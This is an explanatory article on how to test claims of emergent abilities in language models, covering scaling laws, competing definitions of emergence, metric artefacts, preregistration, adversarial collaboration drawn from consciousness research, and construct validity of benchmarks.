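# Designing interdisciplinary tests for emergent AI abilities, and telling real emergence from measurement artefacts

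## What emergence claims say and how language models are tested

An emergent ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is one that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Researchers began to use the term widely in 2022 for a pattern in the test scores of language models, the programs behind chatbots. On some tasks, every small model scored no better than chance, but a larger one scored far better. Some of these jumps reflect a change in the model, while others are measurement artefacts, produced by the way of measuring, such as a scoring rule that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Computer scientists can build and run the tests, but psychologists and neuroscientists have long studied what a score reveals about the system behind it, and researchers from all three fields have joined the debate.

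### From text to a test score

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given "The capital of France is", a model might assign a probability of 0.9 to "Paris" and spread the remaining 0.1 over tens of thousands of other tokens. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

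Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a large body of text. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 give losses of 0.11, 0.69 and 4.6, respectively. Training loss is the average over the text, and lower is better.

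Scale means the size of a model or of its training. It is commonly measured by the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) or the amount of computation used in training (C), counted in arithmetic operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.1 × 10²³ operations.

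Kaplan and colleagues also found that loss falls with scale in a regular way. For models with enough training data, they fitted the formula

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N leaves out the parameters that merely encode the vocabulary and word positions. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. Such a power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem, since the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another. Within the range that researchers have measured, though, it is regular enough for a developer to estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it.

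To find out what a model can do, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, or metric. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, set out testing procedures that became common. The tester gives the model a written task with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot) or with several (few-shot, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments). The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so any improvement from the examples happens without further training. This is called in-context learning.

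For a multiple-choice question, the tester computes the probability the model gives each option and takes the most probable one as its answer. With four options, guessing scores 25%. For a question that needs a written answer, the tester lets the model write and then applies a metric such as exact match, which gives 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Brown and colleagues used exact match for arithmetic, with 2,000 random problems of each type. On these problems, guessing scores close to zero.

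A scaling curve plots these scores against scale, usually with logarithmic spacing on the horizontal axis, and each point is a separate model. Brown and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and their loss curve was smooth. The curve for three-digit addition had a different shape. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results: every model below 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Kaplan and colleagues' formula implies that loss fell by only about 18% between the last two models. Because the family contains no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the curve does not show where in that thirteenfold gap accuracy rose, or how steeply.

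### Where the claim came from

The idea that more of the same can produce something different is much older than language models. Its best-known statement in physics is Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. At each level of complexity, he wrote, "entirely new properties appear", and understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. In his most striking example, physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance, for 30 years before anyone did. The essay also discusses the sharp transitions that large systems undergo when they change state, but its main point is that each level of complexity requires new concepts.

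Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, described a related puzzle in language models, whose overall loss was predictable while their specific abilities were not. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes slowly. Besides addition, they cited the scores of Gopher, a model from the laboratory DeepMind, on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 57 subjects from mathematics to law. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

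Many of the tasks in the later debate come from BIG-bench, a collaborative benchmark. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, by Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, describes 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, on topics that include linguistics, childhood development, biology, physics and social bias. The organisers looked for tasks that they believed to be beyond the models of the time. They tested models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters, and had human experts do every task for comparison. Tasks on which scores rose gradually tended to depend on knowledge or memorisation, while tasks with a sudden "breakthrough" often involved several steps or what the organisers called brittle metrics. This first large collection of jumps therefore already raised the suspicion that scoring contributes to them.

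Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, named the phenomenon and gave it its standard definition, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They added that such abilities could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, and that performance typically stays near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. They compared this to a phase transition in physics, such as the freezing of water. Their examples ranged from arithmetic to answering questions in Persian. They also counted prompting and training methods as emergent if these helped only large models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters.

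In the same paper, Wei and colleagues warned against treating the thresholds as fixed. On MMLU, Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, scored well above chance with 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion, after a similar amount of training computation. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, Google's PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, scored near chance. The researchers suggested that better training data and differences in design might explain these results. A claim that an ability "emerges at 100 billion parameters" therefore applies only to one family of models, trained and tested in a particular way.

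Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, disputed the claim. They argued that models change smoothly and predictably with scale, and that the jumps appear mainly because researchers chose metrics that turn a steady improvement in the probability of each correct token into a sudden rise in the score.

### Four senses of "emergent"

Part of the disagreement is over what "emergent" means. The standard definition requires only that an ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, but people who call an ability emergent usually mean it in one of four stricter senses.

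One sense of emergence is a sharp rise with scale, where the score stays flat over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply over a narrow one. Three-digit addition in GPT-3 is the usual example. This sense describes the shape of a curve, so it depends on what the researcher plots on the two axes.

Emergence can also mean a rise in performance that nobody could have predicted from smaller models. One example comes from Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues thought the model's design or training objective might be to blame, and suggested training a model of comparable size with a different architecture. Wei and colleagues report that scale was enough, because PaLM, which has the same general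 design as GPT-3, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters. The earlier scores gave no hint of this because they stayed at chance as the models grew, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

In a third sense, an emergent ability is one that nobody trained the model for. Brown and colleagues tested for such abilities with invented word puzzles, such as recovering "inevitably" from "lyinevitab", because they reasoned that such strings were unlikely to occur in the training text. GPT-3 solved about 38% of the puzzles of this type after seeing examples and under 4% without them. It is hard to decide what counts as training for a task when the training text covers much of what people write. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) lists definitions that Anna Rogers and Alexandra Luccioni collected from the literature, and two of them are nearly opposite: a property that a model shows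 without explicit training for it, and a property that it learned from its training data.

In the remaining sense, emergence is a new organisation inside the model that allows a simpler description of it. The best-known candidate is OthelloGPT, a small network that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that its internal activity represented the state of the board, although its input never included a board. If that is right, we can describe the network as tracking 64 squares, which is far simpler than listing what every parameter does.

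A result can satisfy one of these senses and fail another, as the examples show.

| Result | Sharp rise with scale | Unpredictable from smaller models | Nobody trained for it | New internal organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | Yes, with exact match | Yes, from accuracy alone | Probably: 17 of 2,000 test sums turned up in the training text | Accuracy cannot settle it |
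| Cycled-letter puzzles, GPT-3 | No, mostly smooth | No | Probably | Accuracy cannot settle it |
| Word in Context, PaLM | Yes | Yes | No explicit training | Accuracy cannot settle it |
| Othello board, OthelloGPT | No change of scale involved | Not tested | Yes: the training data held only moves | Partly, and in dispute |

Sharpness and unpredictability are the easiest properties to distinguish. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. A gradual rise in performance can still surprise people if nobody thought to measure it.

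The word puzzles also show that whether an ability looks emergent can depend on the test. Brown and colleagues saw mostly smooth growth with model size on their five word-scrambling tasks, with 100 examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues list a BIG-bench task of recovering a word from its scrambled letters among their sharp jumps, with two examples in the prompt. The tests differ in other ways, so the number of examples may not be the reason. Still, both tests measured much the same ability and included GPT-3 models, yet the curves have different shapes. It is therefore safer to call an ability emergent only in relation to a given test.

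### Why a jump in accuracy may not be enough

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the fullest defence of the sense of emergence that concerns internal organisation. All three researchers work at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, and one is also a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University. They argue that most talk of emergence in language models has little to do with the scientific concept, and that words such as learning, inference and compression describe the same facts adequately.

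Their argument starts from emergence in other sciences. A liquid can be described by tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. Fluid dynamics instead uses a few bulk quantities, such as total mass and pressure, and still predicts what the liquid will do. Replacing many detailed variables with a few summary ones is called coarse-graining. The summary variables "screen off" the details when knowing the details would add nothing to the prediction. For Krakauer and colleagues, any claim of emergence requires at least a new description of this kind, but this minimum does not include an abrupt change.

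To meet this requirement for a language model, researchers must identify summary variables inside the network that explain or predict its behaviour without reference to individual parameters. A curve of benchmark scores cannot supply these variables, and Krakauer and colleagues give several reasons why its resemblance to a phase transition is misleading. An experimenter freezes water by changing one simple quantity, temperature, whereas the "scale" on the axis of a scaling curve combines billions of interdependent parameters, a vast body of human text, or both. It is also unclear whether the abilities of language models have distinct phases. Finally, a jump in accuracy does not establish that the network has reorganised itself. A computer program may go from useless to working perfectly when the programmer adds the final loop, but this sudden success does not count as emergence.

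They add a distinction that makes the standard harder for language models to meet. In physics and chemistry, many simple and nearly identical parts interact by simple rules and produce complex structure, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. Brains, economies and language models instead extract their structure from a complex environment, which they call "knowledge-in". Training adjusts each parameter individually, so it may have built an impressive ability piece by piece from the training text. Such systems can still show emergence, and accepted examples include bird flocks and the visual system, but the researcher has to identify both the local mechanism and the global property that arises from it.

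Krakauer and colleagues apply the term when at least some of five conditions hold:

- Scaling: adding more components of a generic kind produces a new internal organisation that a shorter description can capture.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
- Compression: the model forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or more efficiently.
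- Novel bases: the system arrives at a small set of elements, an internal "alphabet", with which it encodes regularities.
- Generalisation: abilities that arise from one task serve to solve different ones.

Even OthelloGPT does not clearly pass. Krakauer and colleagues cite a later study in which the supposed model of the board looked more like a large "bag of heuristics", or separate rules of thumb, and they see only weak evidence that the network uses this representation to choose its moves. They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving a broad range of problems with a few compact ideas. A pocket calculator, for example, has many capabilities but no intelligence in this sense.

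Not everyone accepts such a strict standard. In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, such as the wetness of water, which a single molecule doesn't have. He notes that researchers have associated discontinuity and unpredictability with emergence, but nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient. Havlík, a philosopher, argues that the abilities of neural networks are emergent in the same way as other natural phenomena, because they belong to the network as a whole and no one can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. He also objects to defining emergence by scale, because if engineers had only ever built large models, the same abilities would exist but there would be no small models that lacked them.

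Havlík's objection to scale is sound, and Krakauer and colleagues could share it. But his own view and McKenzie's are too broad to guide testing. No single neuron can add or translate, so on their views every ability of every network counts as emergent, and the term cannot be used to distinguish one test result from another. Havlík also doubts that a mechanistic explanation could ever be satisfactory, since nobody can deduce a network's abilities from a description of each neuron. Krakauer and colleagues ask instead for a description at a level between the single neuron and the test score.

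Their proposal is hard to apply consistently because "at least some" of five conditions is a loose rule, and two research teams could apply it to the same network and disagree. The evidence it requires is also scarce. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey that adopts the stricter standard, finds such evidence for only a handful of abilities and notes that most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested against that standard. Most published claims are therefore neither confirmed nor refuted. Researchers who have only a scaling curve should claim no more than a sharp, and perhaps unpredictable, rise in performance.

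### What depends on the answer

Developers decide to train larger models partly because they can forecast the loss, but Ganguli and colleagues point out that they cannot use this forecast to predict which abilities the new model will have. A harmful ability may first appear in the larger model, in which case safety tests on smaller models will miss it. The abilities in the published examples are mostly harmless, but harmful ones could follow the same curve. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that abilities emerge suddenly, but they agree that if emergent abilities are real, larger models might one day acquire dangerous skills without warning.

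Mistaken claims about emergence do damage whether they exaggerate a jump in ability or dismiss it. If the jump is an artefact of the metric, a developer who believes it is real will give up on forecasting, although a finer measure would have revealed steady progress in the smaller models. A safety team using the same metric may score a small model at zero and conclude that it lacks an ability that is already partly developed. The opposite mistake is to stop worrying about an ability because its sudden appearance was an artefact. GPT-3 answered 80% of three-digit sums correctly, however it reached that level, and people who use a model encounter its full abilities.

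Wrong explanations can also be expensive. If OpenAI had acted on the idea that GPT-3's design was holding it back on Word in Context, it would have paid to train a second model of similar size to fix a problem that further scaling fixed anyway. Regulators and safety teams who want a simple trigger for testing could miss abilities like those measured by the 14 BIG-bench tasks. If they had used GPT-3 and LaMDA to set a rule that testers could ignore these abilities in any model below 175 billion parameters, the rule would have exempted the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, which already had them.

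## Setting up a joint study

Two teams can test the same models for the same ability and reach opposite conclusions because they mean different things by "emergent", score the answers differently or plot the results against different measures of scale. In a joint study, the team therefore agrees before any testing on the claim to be tested, who does what and the rules for judging the results.

### What each field contributes

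Psychologists know that a person may answer a test question correctly without using the ability being tested. The same is true of models, and a good control condition can expose it. Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, gives the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test with fewer than 300 items. One item is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small." The model must work out what is too small, and changing "small" to "large" changes the answer. By 2020 language models scored over 90%. The test's designers had warned against items that could be solved by simple word association, but other researchers found that more than 10% of the items could be. Another group cut the first half of each sentence, leaving only words like "because it's too large". The models still did better than chance, although nobody could work out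 the answer from what was left. A team that consults psychologists only after writing the items risks discovering such flaws after models have been tested. Psychologists can also collect human data, which is often missing because, as Ivanova points out, researchers assume that people would do well on a test without giving it to them.

Neuroscientists are wary of inferring a brain region's function from its activity alone. A region can be active during a task, or even carry information about it, without contributing to performance. Lesions give stronger evidence. If damage to a region impairs one task and spares another, only the impaired task depends on that region. Researchers can intervene on a language model in the same way, and more precisely. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses Anthropic's experiments on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.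 Anthropic's researchers had identified a set of internal activity patterns, the "J-space", that correspond to what the model is ready to report. While the model read a Spanish passage, they replaced the pattern for Spanish with the one for French. The model then said the language was French and its word for hello was "Bonjour", but it kept writing in Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space patterns impaired flexible reasoning but left most basic abilities intact.

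AI researchers can train new models, save checkpoints (copies of a model partway through training) and repeat a run with a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices made during training). They may also know what the training data contained. Ivanova's first recommendation is to find out whether the developer trained the model on the kind of task in the test, and whether the training text included the test items themselves. Even skilled test designers can't answer those questions without access to the data.

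In a workable division of labour, psychologists approve the items and controls before any model is tested on them, AI researchers fix the models, prompts and settings, and neuroscientists specify which internal change would support a claim of emergence and which intervention would test it. Someone with no stake in the outcome should do the scoring.

### Writing down the claim

The claim "large models can add" is too vague to test. The table lists what a testable claim needs, using the example of a hypothetical repeat of the GPT-3 addition result in a new family of models.

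| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Ability | Adding two three-digit numbers without tools or written working |
| Sense of emergence | A sharp rise with scale |
| Model family | Seven models of one design, with 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens |
| Horizontal axis | Training computation, with logarithmic spacing |
| Metric | Exact match on 2,000 random sums, with one fixed prompt |
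| Size of jump | At least 50 percentage points within a tenfold increase in computation, after a rise of no more than 5 points over the previous tenfold increase |
| Refuting result | The largest model scores above 50%, but no part of the curve meets the rule for a jump |

Suppose the seven models score 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 20 and 80%. Accuracy rises by 77 points over the last tenfold increase and by 3 points over the one before, so the claim holds. If they score 0, 1, 2, 4, 15, 45 and 80%, accuracy rises by 65 points over the last tenfold increase but by 13 over the one before, so the claim fails even though the largest model also scores 80%. If no model passes 50%, the result is inconclusive. With 2,000 sums, the standard error of a score is at most about 1.1 points, so the random choice of sums is unlikely to change the outcome unless a result falls very close to a limit.

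The limits of 50 and 5 points are arbitrary, and another team might reasonably choose others. Choosing them in advance matters more than the exact values, because almost any rising curve can pass for emergence if nobody has specified what wouldn't count.

The wording of the claim must also match the test. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, recommend asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. They show how people use GPQA, a respected science benchmark, to support inflated claims about reasoning. Similarly, a high score in the example would support a claim about three-digit sums but not one about mathematical ability.

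### Choosing the horizontal axis

Three of the eight GPT-3 models are enough to show that a curve can be sharp on one axis and smooth on another. The losses in the table are estimates from Kaplan and colleagues' formula.

| Parameters | Training computation (operations) | Estimated loss | Accuracy on three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 2.20 | Under 1% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.95 | 8% |
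| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.60 | 80% |

On a logarithmic parameter axis, the curve bends sharply upwards. Accuracy rises by about 11 points per tenfold increase in parameters between the two smaller models, and by about 64 points between the two larger ones. On a linear one, the rates are about 0.7 and 0.4 points per billion parameters, so the three results lie close to a straight line and the rise slows a little. Plotted against loss, the curve steepens again, from about 3 points to about 20 points for each 0.1 fall in loss.

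All of these graphs are correct, but logarithmic spacing is the better default. Loss falls by a regular proportion with each tenfold increase in scale, and ordinary spacing squeezes seven of the eight models into the left-hand 8% of the graph, where a flat stretch would be invisible. Researchers who report a "sharp" rise on a logarithmic axis should state that they mean sharp per tenfold increase in scale.

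GPT-3's results form the same shape of curve whether plotted against parameters or computation, because every model in the family trained on the same number of tokens. The choice matters when comparing families that trained on different amounts of data. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, for example, differ greatly in parameters but used similar amounts of computation. Computation is the more useful measure for a developer deciding whether to pay for a larger training run.

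Using training loss as the axis lets researchers compare models that reached the same quality of prediction in different ways, and it is necessary for any claim that an ability begins at a particular loss. The comparison is fair only if researchers measure every model's loss on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

If training steps are the axis, the study follows a single model through its checkpoints, which removes differences of size and design. How sudden a change looks then depends on how often the developer saved checkpoints. If they are 10,000 steps apart, an ability that took 9,000 steps to develop may appear suddenly. Models can also lose abilities as training continues. In *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a mathematical description that allows for both gains and losses along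 this axis. They would call a change only a "candidate" for emergence until it has passed robustness tests, comparison with null models and separate tests of behaviour.

Release date is the weakest choice for the horizontal axis. The eight GPT-3 models appeared together, so the whole rise becomes a vertical column of points. Across different products, size, data, training methods and tools can all change along with the date. Plotting by date can show how fast publicly available models are improving, but not that scale is the reason.

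### Committing to the rules in advance

Preregistration means recording predictions and analysis rules before seeing the data, preferably in a public registry that records the date. Psychologists adopted it after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

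Vaccaro argues that the practice matters even more for experiments on language models, because trying another prompt or model takes seconds and costs pennies. To demonstrate the danger, she tested for anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull a later estimate towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions of one experiment. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the anchoring index. The models' scores ranged from below zero, the reverse of anchoring, to above 1. A researcher could have picked a few versions and reported human-like anchoring, or none.

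In her preregistration template, Vaccaro asks for exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the rules for excluding answers, and a history of pilot tests, including how many prompts the researchers tried. This history addresses the obvious way to cheat, which is to search privately for a version of the experiment that works and then register it. She concedes that researchers can still lie, but they would have to do so on the record. Other researchers have objected that preregistration has little point when an experiment is so cheap to run. She replies that the low cost makes an unreported search easy.

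The template also allows rules that depend on pilot results. In one example, the researchers give the model more context if accuracy is below 20% and switch to harder items if it is above 90%. An emergence study needs to adapt these rules, since near-zero scores in small models are part of the claim. Any change should apply to every model in the family, and it is safer to run the pilot on a different family.

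Two recent studies show how preregistration works in practice. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) predicted, before its main experiment, that a transition in a network of language models would occur at 0.435 ± 0.03. Such a specific prediction is easier to refute than most claims about emergence. However, the researchers recorded it in their own time-stamped files rather than an outside registry, so readers have to trust the date. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) publicly registered a prediction that a model's internal activity would reflect a competitive motive more strongly than its answers did. The paper reports that the data did not support this prediction and lists the departures from the plan, including some made after a first analysis.

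### Agreeing with opponents on a test

A team can preregister a test that its favoured view is bound to pass. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design an experiment together, and each side states in advance which results would count against its view.

A prominent example from neuroscience is the Cogitate Consortium's test of two theories of consciousness (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain amplifies the information and broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and it is probably located towards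 the back of the brain. Proponents of both theories worked with neutral researchers on the design, the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. They published the plan two years before the results (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*).

The neutral researchers collected and analysed all the data. They showed 256 people clear images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging (120 people), magnetic sensors outside the head (102) or electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients (34). For the first two methods, they refined the analysis on a third of the data and ran the final test on the rest.

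| Question | GNWT proponents expected | IIT proponents expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what the person sees? | The prefrontal cortex holds this information | The back of the brain is best, and adding the front does not help | Both areas revealed the category of image, but only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | Short bursts at the front when it appears and disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back showed lasting activity, and none of 655 at the front showed both bursts |
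| Which areas synchronise? | Front and back, briefly | Areas within the back, throughout | The planned measure supported neither side |

Both theories failed a central prediction. GNWT predicted a burst when the image disappeared and IIT predicted synchrony, but neither was found. The consortium declined to name a winner and published each side's interpretation alongside its own. IIT's proponents said the results supported their main claim and attributed the missing synchrony to poor coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that GNWT's proponents also published their interpretation.

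Other scientists disputed whether such an experiment could test IIT. More than 100 academics had accused the theory of being pseudoscience. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examined that charge critically, looking for lessons for the field. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) defended the charge in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, arguing that nobody can calculate the theory's central quantity for a human brain and that the experiments that supposedly tested IIT did not address its core claims. Ferrante and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They tested the proposed locations in the brain because the mathematical core was hard to test directly, and acknowledged that a theorist could change the location and keep the core.

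The method has other limits. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that each project is expensive and takes years, and that there are more than two dozen theories to compare. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns that looking for a test on which every side can make a prediction may lead to one that is peripheral to all their theories. Cogitate also lacked a formal way of combining mixed results. Intrepid, another adversarial project on consciousness, has one. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, its members register all their predictions and will weigh the results with a Bayesian model comparison set out in advance.

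Researchers who disagree about emergence could copy most of this at far lower cost, at least where the models already exist. Those who think a jump is an artefact of the metric would name a partial-credit metric that should make it disappear, and those who think it is real would agree to that metric before seeing the scores. The result would count against a sharp change if the jump disappeared, and against an artefact if it remained. The two sides would also need to agree beforehand on what to conclude if the jump disappeared in one family of models but not in another, since Cogitate's experience suggests that mixed results are likely.

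### Closed and open models

The choice of models limits what a team can claim. Outsiders can send prompts to closed commercial models and read the answers. Developers of open-weight models release the parameters, so anyone can run the models and examine their internal activity. Fully open model families also include checkpoints and training data.

| Claim | Closed model | Open weights only | Open family with checkpoints and data |
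|---|---|---|---|
| This version can do the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The ability rises with scale | Only if the developer offers several sizes and discloses their scale | If there are several comparable sizes | Yes |
| The ability appears at a certain point in training | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody trained the model for it | No | No | Yes, if the data cover every stage of training |
| The model has a new internal organisation | No | Its final state, but not how it formed | Yes |

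Ivanova concludes that basic research on cognitive abilities should prioritise open models. Studies of closed models still have practical value, since these are often the most capable and many people rely on them, but the results may not replicate or generalise. If an ability exists only in the most advanced closed models, researchers have little choice but to study it there. They can report that the ability is present, but should leave open how it arose.

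Closed models may also change or disappear before a study ends. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) required two updates to one preregistration because of model substitutions. Substitutions are especially damaging to an emergence study, because replacing one model in a family can create or remove a jump. Vaccaro recommends recording a closed model's exact version and access date and archiving every input and output. For an open model, she recommends recording the checkpoint's hash, a code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. These precautions can't restore a closed model that its developer has withdrawn, so a team should finish testing the whole family within a short period.

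### What joint efforts have produced

Cooperation with a developer can partly overcome the limits of a closed model. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop GNWT, exchanged questions and results with Anthropic in May and June 2026, while its report on the J-space was still changing. They pointed out that the report had not established an all-or-nothing switch, which their theory requires, and proposed showing a model images of increasing contrast to see whether J-space activity switches on at a threshold while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. Anthropic's later analyses partly tested this. When the model was given ambiguous evidence, its early layers represented the ambiguity, while the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one possibility. The exchange led to new experiments, but Dehaene and Naccache were looking for signs of their own theory in a model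 that outsiders cannot examine, so the findings would be stronger if a sceptic had helped to design the tests.

A workshop at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) had a broader aim and less concrete results. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes how people from universities, industry, nonprofits and policy drew on psychology and neuroscience to discuss what AI benchmarks measure. The organisers included Olawale Salaudeen, Angelina Wang and Sanmi Koyejo; Koyejo was one of the three researchers who had called emergent abilities a possible mirage. Some of the organisers had already proposed a way to check whether evidence supports a claim about AI, in *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025). In one exercise, participants walked to different parts of the room to show how far they agreed with provocative statements. They had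 almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means in AI, or on whether AI systems have it at all.

Some of the workshop's organisers have begun an "AI Construct Lexis", a shared reference work on AI traits and terms modelled on the Cognitive Atlas used in cognitive science. The workshop did not produce a new test, and the article mentions a technical paper only as a possibility. Google DeepMind has proposed its own cognitive framework.

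A shared vocabulary would be useful because the same word often means different things in different fields. In psychology, "attention" means selecting some information over the rest, while in most language models it is a calculation that combines information from different tokens. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for treating two things as the same because they share a name, and "jangle fallacy" for treating related things as different because their names differ. Without waiting for the field to agree, a joint team can write a one-page glossary that ties each disputed term to a measurement, and have a member from each field sign it before anyone writes a test item. "Reasoning", for example, could refer to a score on named items under named controls.

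## Defining the ability and checking that the test measures it

A team can define "addition" in a glossary, but it still has to show that its test measures addition. Psychologists call the underlying ability a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the construct rather than something else, such as memory for the answers. Psychologists developed the idea for traits like personality, which nobody can observe directly.

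### Addition as an example

Suppose the team defines addition as working out the sum of two whole numbers from their digits, without tools. This definition includes carrying but excludes remembering the sum from the training text, understanding a word problem and writing the answer in a set format, although a test may require all three. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends stating such exclusions, especially for disputed terms, and measuring the parts of an ability separately. Here, the team could report separate scores for sums with and without carrying.

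The test items must also cover the whole definition. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it would cope with larger numbers.

The next check is how the score correlates with scores on other tests. Models that add well should also tend to subtract well (convergent validity), and their addition scores should be less closely related to their scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). If addition correlates as strongly with history as with subtraction, the data are no evidence of a separate arithmetical ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes this argument about mathematics benchmarks.

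Discriminant validity is hard to establish for language models because larger models do better at almost everything. Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 varied tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. The average was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could explain. A team that tests models of very different sizes should make the same correction, because otherwise any two abilities may look related.

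Finally, the score should predict performance outside the test. If two models of similar size differ widely in their addition scores, the higher-scoring one should make fewer mistakes when adding up invoices. If it doesn't, the difference may come from the test itself.

### What benchmark designers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often designers take such steps. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences for new language-model benchmarks. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189 articles, and screening with a small language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then reviewed these and kept 445.

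| What the article does | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark is supposed to measure | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Includes a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses exact match for at least part of the scoring | 81.3% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |

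Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned contested terms. In 61.2% of cases, the designers described what they were measuring as a composite of several abilities, which makes a single total score hard to interpret.

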